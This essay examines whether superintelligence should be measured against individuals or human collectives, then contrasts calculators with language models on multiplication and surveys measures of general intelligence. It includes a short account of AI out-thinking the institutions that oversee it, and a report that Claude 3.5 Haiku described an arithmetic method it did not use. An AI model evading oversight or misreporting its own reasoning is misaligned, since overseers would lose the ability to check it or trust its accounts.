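# Whether general AI would be smarter than human groups, and how calculators differ from general reasoners

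## The claim, its versions and the terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical general AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. It is usually contrasted with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Most descriptions of either compare the machine with one person, but people usually solve hard problems in teams, companies and research fields, building on what earlier generations wrote down. Some researchers expect a general AI to out-think both these groups and their individual members. Others hold that human intelligence has always been collective, so a machine could surpass every individual and still fall well short of what people do together.

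Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "smarter than all humans", which can mean smarter than each individual human (the distributive reading) or smarter than all humans working together (the collective reading). The difference is easier to see in "This lorry is heavier than all the cars in the street", which can mean heavier than each car or heavier than all of them combined.

The entrepreneur Elon Musk treats AI smarter than any human and AI smarter than humanity collectively as separate milestones. In a conversation at Davos in January 2026, whose transcript the World Economic Forum published, he thought AI might reach the first by the end of that year, or by the end of 2027 at the latest. He gave 2030 or 2031 for the second, and offered little argument for either estimate. Fortune (2026), reporting from the same meeting, used only the collective version and defined superintelligence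 as AI "smarter than all humans combined".

The collective claim is stronger than the individual one. A group can in principle give a task to its most capable member, so a machine that outperforms the group at its best also outperforms everyone in it. But a machine could outperform each member and still not match what they can do together.

The gap between the two claims matters for catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition for a ban on building such systems, lists loss of control and even human extinction among the concerns. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, the institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, puts the chance of losing control within a few decades well above 50% if an unrestrained race produces superintelligent robots by the billion.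 What stands in the way of such an outcome is mostly groups: developers' safety staff, outside auditors, regulators, courts, security services. If AI surpasses every individual but not these institutions, a team can still pool what its members notice and catch a plan that would have fooled any one of them. If AI out-thinks the institutions too, they can no longer act as a check by their own efforts, and people have to rely on the AI's good behaviour or on other AI systems to watch it. (Whether a machine would need to out-think humanity in order to overpower it is a separate matter.)

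### Narrow systems, general reasoners and AGI

A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks and cannot apply that skill to others. A general reasoner can understand, learn and solve problems across many different domains, including new ones. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are narrow systems with superhuman skill. According to *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to extend human intellect, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such systems "domain-specific" superintelligences, which are vastly better than people inside one cognitive domain and of no use outside it.

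Skill and range are separate scales. In *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain. "Par-human" means about as good as most people. "Weakly superhuman" means better than everyone most of the time and better than most people all of the time, and "strongly superhuman" means better than everyone by a significant margin. The highest grade, "optimal", means that no improvement is possible. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because no machine can beat a careful human at games like noughts and crosses.

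AGI marks a much lower point. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things, because current models already are and lack only generality. In their scheme, a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks but never exceeded them would fall between AGI and ASI. Such a system would have a far wider range than any single person, though the leading specialist in any one field could still match it there.

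The word "superintelligence" also has a newer, looser use. According to Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*, President Trump proposed it in September 2026 as a new name for artificial intelligence in general, which removes the comparison with humans.

### The main definitions side by side

The oldest definition in common use comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Bostrom gave one definition in his paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and a better-known one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *AI as IA* quotes. The table lists these three definitions with the recent ones.

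| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | On what | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "any man however clever" | all intellectual activities | Distributive |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "the best human brains" | practically every field | Distributive |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | "humans" | virtually all domains of interest | Left open by the wording |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "all humans" | essentially all cognitive tasks | Ambiguous |
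| Tegmark in CBS News, 2026 | "all 8 billion of us", together | not specified | Collective |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | large collectives of human experts | virtually all tasks and domains | Collective |

Good argued from his definition that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, which could then do the same. The distributive wording weakens this argument because single people do not design computers. Bostrom noted in the 1990s that producing a new chip took about 400 engineers. A machine that surpassed the cleverest of them could help the team greatly, but to continue without them, it would have to do the whole team's work. Good's argument therefore requires something nearer the collective reading, at least for the groups that build computers and AI.

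Tegmark's remark does not settle what the petition means, even though he leads the organisation behind it. He gave an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all of humanity together as an example that "would certainly count", which does not rule out less capable machines. The Future of Life Institute also wrote "most" cognitive tasks in its press release, instead of essentially all of them as in the petition. People who signed may have had quite different machines in mind.

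Surveys can have the same problem, although careful wording avoids it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reissued an expert survey from 2012 and 2013, asked respondents to suppose that machines had reached roughly human level at most professions. They then estimated the chance of machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answer was 10% within two years of that point and 75% within thirty. The phrase "every human" makes the question distributive, so the answers don't directly estimate when, or whether, AI would surpass a profession as a whole.

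### The expert-collective threshold

Genewein and colleagues work out the collective reading in the most detail, partly because one ASI might consist of millions of copies running in parallel, much as a language model does today, and it would then be unclear whether to call it an individual or a crowd. They make this question largely irrelevant by requiring an ASI to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually everything people do.

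They compare the ASI with an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology, textbooks and education of 2010. The group is about the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field, and 20,000 experts would do 200,000 years of work in that time. The ASI must reliably do better, and in roughly a tenth of the time or less.

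According to a footnote, the humans may answer in whatever way works best, whether through a group of the ideal size or one brilliant individual, recruited from the whole human population. Beating a committee that talked its best member out of the right answer therefore wouldn't be enough for the machine to meet the threshold. This also makes the threshold stricter than outperforming most real organisations, which are rarely so well coordinated.

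The date is there because people can do more with better tools. Without it, in the extreme case, a human team could meet any challenge by first inventing an ASI and then asking it for the answer, so no machine would ever count as superhuman. The DeepMind researchers note that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do this.

One drawback of fixing the date is that the imagined experts have no language models. A machine could meet the standard and still perform worse than a research field of 2026 whose members all use AI. This matters because the people who would have to supervise the machine would also be using AI.

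Genewein and colleagues consider a definition that would address this worry. Under their "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI when it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They decide against it. It might set a much higher bar, because people working with AI could keep improving the joint result long after the AI had passed the other threshold. They also think the definition could mislead, because even if people had no thinking left to contribute, they would still be needed to direct an ASI towards results that people find useful and worthwhile.

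Nobody can run the 2010 experiment, of course. At best one can compare a machine with what a real field achieved in a decade, or hold smaller contests. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a version that researchers could calculate. It sorts tasks into families and, for each family $F$, measures the AI's lead over an ensemble of experts working under the same constraints:

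$$m(F) = \frac{q_A(F) - q_H(F)}{\sigma_\Delta(F)}$$

$q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the AI's work and of the experts' work. The denominator is the standard error of the difference, the spread of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The AI wins a family when $m$ reaches a chosen cut-off, such as 2. To count as superintelligent, it must win every family and also meet conditions on self-improvement and coordination.

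The formula makes the collective reading testable, but it measures how sure we can be that the AI leads, not how large its lead is. If the AI's average lead is a tenth of the spread, then over 400 tasks $m = 0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$ and the AI passes, though few people would describe so small a lead as far above human ability.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book also describes three forms that superintelligence might take, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be faster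 than a human mind.

The collective form is strongest on parallel tasks, which many workers can split up and do at once. Speed matters more on serial tasks, where each step needs the result of the one before, so extra workers mostly wait. The guide's example is finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would.

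The guide tentatively concludes that a speed superintelligence could do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything. It raises one objection, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another. This reply works only if the fast mind has different approaches to try, because speeding up a mind does not supply them.

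Bostrom himself thinks the distinction fades in the long run, because each form could eventually be used to create the others.

In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies and the scientific community were superintelligences, although they consist of many intellects and do things that no individual can. He wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one brain; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. In his book he also excludes them, because he defines a collective superintelligence as one that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system, including existing collectives. "Current" here means the early twenty-first century, and he grants that humanity today might come close to qualifying if the comparison were with the Pleistocene. So Bostrom, like the DeepMind researchers, found that a comparison with human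 groups has to specify a date.

### Which group?

It also needs a particular group, and writers on the subject may have any of these in mind:

- a panel, meaning a handful of experts who confer and give a joint answer;
- a crowd, meaning many people who answer separately and whose answers someone then combines, for example by averaging;
- a company, whose staff divide the work under common direction and keep at it for years;
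- a research field, in which thousands of specialists build on one another's published results with nobody in overall charge;
- humanity, with all its institutions, tools and written knowledge.

An AI can beat one kind of human group and lose to another on the same subject. A system that reads the files of patients with a rare disease might identify the disease more often than a panel of five specialists who confer for an hour over each file. The same system might do far worse at explaining what causes the disease than the research field, which has had twenty years, laboratories and a long record of failed trials. Part of the field's advantage is equipment and time, so a fair comparison requires stating what each side had to work with.

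Humanity is a special case because its eight billion members have never all worked together on anything. They compete, keep secrets and pursue opposed aims. An AI might therefore be less capable than a united humanity would be, but still more capable than anything humans actually organise.

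## How a calculator differs from a general reasoner

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any committee of mathematicians, but nobody concludes that it is smarter than the committee. A machine can beat a group at a task without being a general reasoner, so a win over a group means little unless we know whether the machine is one. The multiplication 4827 × 3916 = 18,902,532 illustrates most of the difference between a calculator and a general reasoner.

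### The calculator's method

A simple calculator has one circuit that adds two numbers and another that shifts a number one place to the left. To multiply 4827 by 3916, it works through the digits of 3916 from the right. It adds 4827 six times for the 6, shifts 4827 one place left, and adds the result once for the 1. It then shifts again and adds nine times for the 9, and shifts once more and adds three times for the 3. The running total after each digit is 28,962, then 77,232, then 4,421,532, and finally 18,902,532. Designs vary, but engineers always fix the steps before anyone types in a number.

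An eight-digit calculator correctly multiplies all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, although its makers never tried them all. The largest product, 9999 × 9999 = 99,980,001, just fits on the display. The calculator multiplies by repeated column addition, and each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which gives only 200 combinations. If the circuit handles those correctly and performs the steps in the right order, every answer that fits on the display is exact.

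### The same product inside a language model

A language model has no built-in procedure for multiplication. It is a large network of adjustable numbers that learns to predict the next piece of text, and any ability it has to multiply 4827 by 3916 comes from training. Without a calculator, it can either answer at once or write out some working first, and this choice greatly affects its accuracy. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with its reasoning set to maximum and 14.2% with it set to minimum.

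Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 when it answers at once. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another finds the last digit using a memorised entry for numbers that end in 6 and 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. It had learned to explain sums from people's explanations, separately from how it learned to do them.

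Other studies have found related mechanisms. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating positions on it, a method the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for separate digit positions. In *a geometric calculator*, a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, a model does several small sums in parallel, each keeping only the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. Researchers disagree about how unified these mechanisms are. Some earlier work concluded that models use a collection of rules of thumb, each of which works for a limited range of inputs, whereas *All for One* (2025) reports a single subnetwork that handles sums in symbols and in words.

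Multiplication is harder to do in one go. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, as $x_0, x_1, \dots$ and $y_0, y_1, \dots$, and treat missing digits as zeros. Column $n$ of the long multiplication then has the total

$$t_n = u_{n-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{n} x_i\, y_{n-i}$$

where $u_{n-1}$ is the carry from the column to its right, and the first column has none. The last digit of $t_n$ goes into the answer, and whatever stands in front of it becomes the next carry, $u_n$. For 4827 × 3916 this gives:

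| Digit, from the right | Products in the column | Sum plus incoming carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7×6 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 2nd | 7×1, 2×6 | 19 + 4 = 23 | 3 | 2 |
| 3rd | 7×9, 2×1, 8×6 | 113 + 2 = 115 | 5 | 11 |
| 4th | 7×3, 2×9, 8×1, 4×6 | 71 + 11 = 82 | 2 | 8 |
| 5th | 2×3, 8×9, 4×1 | 82 + 8 = 90 | 0 | 9 |
| 6th | 8×3, 4×9 | 60 + 9 = 69 | 9 | 6 |
| 7th | 4×3 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 8 | 1 |
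| 8th | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth digit depends on ten of the sixteen digit products. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks on problems of this size. Networks trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right, and a larger network did no better. They learned to produce the digits at the two ends but never the four in the middle. On this product, such a network would probably produce the leading 1 and the final 532, and guess the 8902 between them.

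The same small network reached 100% when the researchers included written working in the training examples and then gradually removed it. The network learned to store the digit products internally and fetch them as needed, so the earlier failure came from the training rather than from a limit on what the network could represent. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty more fundamentally to the layout of the problem, since the school method needs only two digits and a carry at each step. That probably also explains why written working helps language models so much.

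When small models do answer at once, their mistakes are often near misses. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right when both numbers had two digits, but only 0.8% when one had three digits and the other four. Another model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave wrong answers that were off by 1.1% on average, which would be an error of about 200,000 for 4827 × 3916. Larger models start making mistakes at larger numbers. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told GPT-5.2 to reply with only the number. It was right for every pair of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82.

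Language models that write out their working have quickly become better at multiplication. In an interview with AIhub, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication and that its successor o1 struggled beyond nine digits. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got all 20 of the four-digit products right, and every longer product too, up to 20 digits.

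Length still matters, partly because a model can run out of the space allowed for its working. Mistral Large 4 got all 20 problems right at 15 digits but only 7 of 20 at 20 digits, and it ran out of space in all 13 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol's errors are more worrying because it gave finished answers that looked just like its correct ones. It made three errors in 100 long additions, all on numbers of 300 or 1,000 digits.

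### A word problem that contains it

Suppose somebody asks how much a school district spends in a year if it has 4,827 pupils and spends $3,916 on each of them. A general reasoner first has to see that an equal amount for each pupil calls for multiplication. It can then pass 4827 × 3916 to a calculator and check the result. Rounding both numbers up gives 5,000 × 4,000 = 20 million, so the answer should be somewhat below $20 million, and it should end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. These checks would probably catch a mistyped or missing digit.

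With a calculator, a person does all of this except the multiplication. Language models now do much of it themselves, though not perfectly. Mohsenvand trained a small model to carry out exact arithmetic and to recognise when a conversation needed it. The model set up the right calculation for 92.8% of new word problems. In the other 7% or so, exact arithmetic didn't help because the model had set up the wrong calculation. The training also made the model slightly worse at the rest of the job, and it scored 5.8 percentage points lower on fresh school-level word problems than the version without the training.

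### Where the two differ

A calculator accepts digits and operators, and is limited only by the size of the numbers it can handle. A language model accepts a much wider range of inputs, such as a school problem written in English or Portuguese, entered in a spreadsheet, or photographed on a worksheet. However, there is no clearly defined set of problems for which a user can rely on every answer it gives.

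A calculator's skill is also limited to the task it was built for. It can help someone work out a date, but only after that person has turned the problem into a sum. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 in text that isn't written as arithmetic. In tables of astronomical observations, the component helps predict the minute at which a measurement ends. In academic citations, it helps predict the year of publication, which can be calculated from the journal's founding date and volume number. When the researchers substituted the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In each case the model must first work out that there is something to add, and how it does that is still unclear.

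Those are small transfers between familiar kinds of text. Newer models also cope with tasks they have not met before. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of how the model plays unfamiliar video games, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules, invented a compact notation for its notes and built its own tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 99.9% on those games and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. (How to put a number on generality is a separate problem.)

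A general reasoner can also choose its method. To work out the school budget, it might estimate, write out the long multiplication, use a calculator or look up the district's published accounts, depending on how exact the answer needs to be. But Sato points out that a model with a calculator available may work out a small product without using it and make a mistake. In Mohsenvand's tests, an untrained model with four examples to follow called for exact arithmetic in only about 81% of the cases that needed it. Training raised this to about 99%.

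A calculator also gives an answer when the question lacks the information needed for one. Suppose the district has 4,827 pupils and spends $3,916 on each *school*. Multiplying the two numbers still gives 18,902,532, but the figure means nothing, and a careful person would ask how many schools there are. Language models have some ability to notice this kind of gap. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. But when they gave it only the start of a sentence to complete, with no sign that it was acting as an assistant, it made up the answer "pickleball". The caution came from later training, and a model may show it in some settings but not others.

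A calculator is more reliable than a general reasoner, and Mohsenvand shows why. In his system, also called Sketchpad, a small language model does arithmetic on a grid and sees only three cells at each step, so it can encounter only 2,446 different views. Mohsenvand proved that if the model handles all of them correctly, its steps are correct for numbers of any length, provided that the ordinary software around it arranges the steps properly. He also proved that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee when each step may depend on the earlier ones, as it does when a language model writes out its reasoning. A general reasoner can still be right nearly every time, but the ability to look back over everything so far, which makes it useful, also prevents tests from guaranteeing that it is always correct.

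### Chess, Go, proteins and a humanoid robot

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was clearly a calculator rather than a general reasoner. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned by hand. It found moves that its makers could not have found, but it could not play draughts or determine whether a position was worth analysing.

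DeepMind's AlphaZero is harder to classify because its learning method was fairly general but each trained player was narrow. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The same method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the network that had mastered Go could not play chess. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss the theoretical limits of intelligence, saying that one should compare a learning algorithm with another learning algorithm, not with a trained model. Even as a method, AlphaZero needed somebody to supply a game with exact rules and a clear winner, and the budget question has neither.

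AlphaFold shows that learning alone does not make a system general. It learned to predict protein shapes from known examples, without being programmed with the rules of how amino acid chains fold, and it can predict the shapes of proteins it has never seen. It does generalise, but only within one kind of problem. It cannot suggest which protein a team should study, or notice that the disease they are investigating has some other cause. Models that forecast hurricanes are limited in the same way.

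A general language model controlling a robot is nearly the opposite case. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. One task, similar to the school problem, was to add a given number to the one on an abacus. The model had to read the beads, do the sum and move the right beads with the robot's hands. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at this task.

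It was far less impressive at housework. No model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. The models also had help. As Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes, they wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Anthropic had found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they must drive a robot's joints themselves, and do much better when they supervise a controller that somebody has already trained. So part of the credit belongs to a narrow system, much as a calculator deserves part of the credit for the school budget. (Whether enough narrow tools could add up to a general reasoner is a question for later.)

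The gap between general and specialised models is narrowing even in direct robot control. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, GPT-6 Astra was briefly the top-rated model on one robot-control benchmark, ahead of systems built for the purpose. But it often paused for seconds to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most jobs. These results suggest that Astra is a fairly general reasoner that is still poor at physical execution.

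### The objection that a language model is only a calculator

One could object that calculators and general reasoners don't really differ. A language model runs on chips that only multiply and add numbers, billions of times for every word it produces. Given the model's internal numbers and a very long time, a person could work out its next word with a pocket calculator. On this view, the model is a very big calculator, and "reasoning" only describes how its output looks to us.

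The description of the hardware is correct, but the argument also assumes that a system built entirely from arithmetic can do only what a calculator can do. That doesn't follow, because a system can do things that none of its parts can do. A transistor only switches a current on or off, yet a calculator made of transistors can multiply 4827 by 3916.

A general reasoner can also fail at arithmetic that its own hardware does easily. The chips that ran GPT-5.2 could multiply 127 by 82, and they were doing vast numbers of multiplications when the model gave the wrong answer, but the model couldn't use that ability. Since being made of arithmetic did not make the model good at arithmetic, that fact can hardly settle whether the model is good at anything else.

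To find out what a whole model can do, one has to test it or look inside at a level above single multiplications. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that the model first represented Texas and then moved from Texas to Austin. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with the one for California, it answered Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it activated "rabbit" as a possible ending before starting the second line, then composed the line to lead there. A pocket calculator has nothing inside it that corresponds to such a plan. The model's computation is all arithmetic underneath, but a description in terms of states, capitals and rhymes predicts what happens when somebody interferes with it.

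Refuting the objection does not show that language models reason well, or at all. A weather simulation is also more than its additions, but it is not a general reasoner. Evidence of generality has to come from performance on many different tasks, and the tracing studies add only limited support. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. In the Dallas example, the model used a direct shortcut to the answer alongside the two-step route.

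The sceptic can also argue that a patchwork of learned methods may fail in places nobody thought to test, as it did on 127 × 82, and that a system that fails without warning is a poor substitute for people who know when a problem is beyond them. Strong results on unfamiliar games make it hard to maintain that these models only repeat patterns from their training, but they don't rule out such failures. Asking the model how it reached an answer isn't enough to solve the problem either, since a model that adds by one method may give an apparently sincere description of another.

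## What makes intelligence general, and whether narrow systems add up to it

A language model can be far more general than a calculator even if it sometimes fails without warning. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how general a system is, but these rely on different definitions of generality. Some are based on what a system can already do across many tasks, and others on how quickly it learns a new one.

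### Legg and Hutter's measure

The broadest proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any game, test or problem that shows the agent something, lets it act and rewards it for the result. The formula adds up the agent's scores over all environments, with more weight on simple ones:

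$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
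- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the third environment and 0 in the others gets 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525, more than four times as much, even though the specialist outscores it in the third environment.

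Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as their example of a specialist. It scores very high at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. They conclude that it is less intelligent than a very simple program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. They also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

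The formula does not restrict how the agent works internally, so the agent could be a company or a research field. In principle, one could score a machine and a human group on the same scale.

Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents on randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

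The weights also depend on the reference computer, which is a deeper problem. On a different one, the specialist's task might need a program of only one bit, and the other two tasks four and five bits. The specialist would then get 0.5 and the generalist only 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32) ≈ 0.36. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference computer was simple. Eight years later Hutter, one of the measure's inventors, took a much harsher view. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) called the score "entirely subjective".

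The preference for simple environments has critics too. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, so a realistic hospital or stock market would hardly affect the score. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

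Genewein and colleagues still use the measure, though not literally, to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum. They also note that a specialised algorithm may beat the best possible general learner on any particular set of benchmarks, but the general learner eventually wins as the set broadens.

### Learning speed, levels and test batteries

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two players with the same background reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20,000, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Chollet objects to treating skill itself as intelligence because a developer with enough practice data or built-in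 knowledge can give a system high skill at almost any task without making it better at the next one.

A calculator and a finished chess engine both score zero on Chollet's measure because neither learns. GPT-6 Astra's success at working out unfamiliar video games is much closer to what he has in mind. But the model had already trained on an enormous amount of text, and it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from that training rather than from an ability to learn efficiently.

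In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) use a grid to separate performance from breadth. The rows are performance levels, from Level 0, "No AI", to Level 5, "Superhuman". A Level 1 system, called "Emerging", is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Level 5 requires it to outperform everyone. The columns are "Narrow" and "General". A general system must be able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and to reach a level it must perform at that level on most of them.

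Morris and her colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 in the narrow column, Deep Blue at Level 4 and the modern chess engine Stockfish at Level 5. They put ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at Level 1 in the general column. Newer models are harder to place. If they are still not general enough for Level 2, as Genewein and colleagues think, GPT-6 Astra belongs in the same box as the first ChatGPT, which suggests the grid is too coarse.

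Part of the problem is that the grid has only two columns, so it classifies every system as either general or not. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) instead grade generality in levels. In *Defining AI Agents*, the top level is a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks in every domain.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses tests that psychologists developed for people to score ten abilities, worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for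 storing long-term memories.

A calculator would score about 3% at most. Arithmetic is one of five areas of mathematics and is worth about two points, while fast arithmetic is one of ten speed tests and is worth about one. The calculator would probably score lower, since the arithmetic tests include word problems. A chess engine would score zero because it could not read the questions.

| Definition | Calculator | Chess engine | Frontier language model |
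|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Close to zero | Very low, below a simple learning program | Cannot be calculated, presumably far higher |
| Chollet | Zero | Zero once training or programming ends | Substantial, but hard to separate from training |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 0, narrow | Level 4 or 5, narrow | Level 1, general, in 2023; arguably still so |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 3% at most | About 0% | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |

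The equal weights in the last scheme are open to doubt. A system that cannot retain anything new scores zero for memory but loses only ten points, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system should count as generally intelligent. An employee who forgot every meeting by the next morning would lose much more than a tenth of their usefulness. A high total score can therefore hide a failure that undermines the system's other abilities.

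*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on ten faculties and keeps the results as a profile instead of adding up the scores. A system might beat the median person, or reach the 99th percentile, on all ten. A stricter test in a footnote requires it to equal the best person in the sample on every faculty.

Even that test compares the machine with individual people. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they exclude the combined knowledge and skills of educated people from the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this family of definitions with stating precisely whom the machine has to match. A score of 100% would be good evidence that an AI had matched an educated adult, but little evidence about whether it could replace a team of them.

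### The objection that no intelligence is truly general

Some researchers think the concept of general intelligence is mistaken, and they often cite the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A related result covers prediction.

Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day, and a forecaster sees it for three days and must predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day histories. Each of the eight possible three-day beginnings occurs in two of them, once followed by "on" and once by "off". Any rule for predicting the fourth day from the first three will therefore be right in 8 of the 16 histories, whether it expects the lamp to stay as it was on the third day, to change, or anything else.

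This result assumes that all 16 histories count equally. But real lamps usually stay as they were, because somebody has to press a switch to change them, and most days nobody does. If the lamp stays as it was three times out of four, the forecaster who expects no change is right 75% of the time and the one who expects change only 25%. The theorem still holds, but it describes an average over possible worlds that mostly have no pattern, and no forecaster will ever face most of them.

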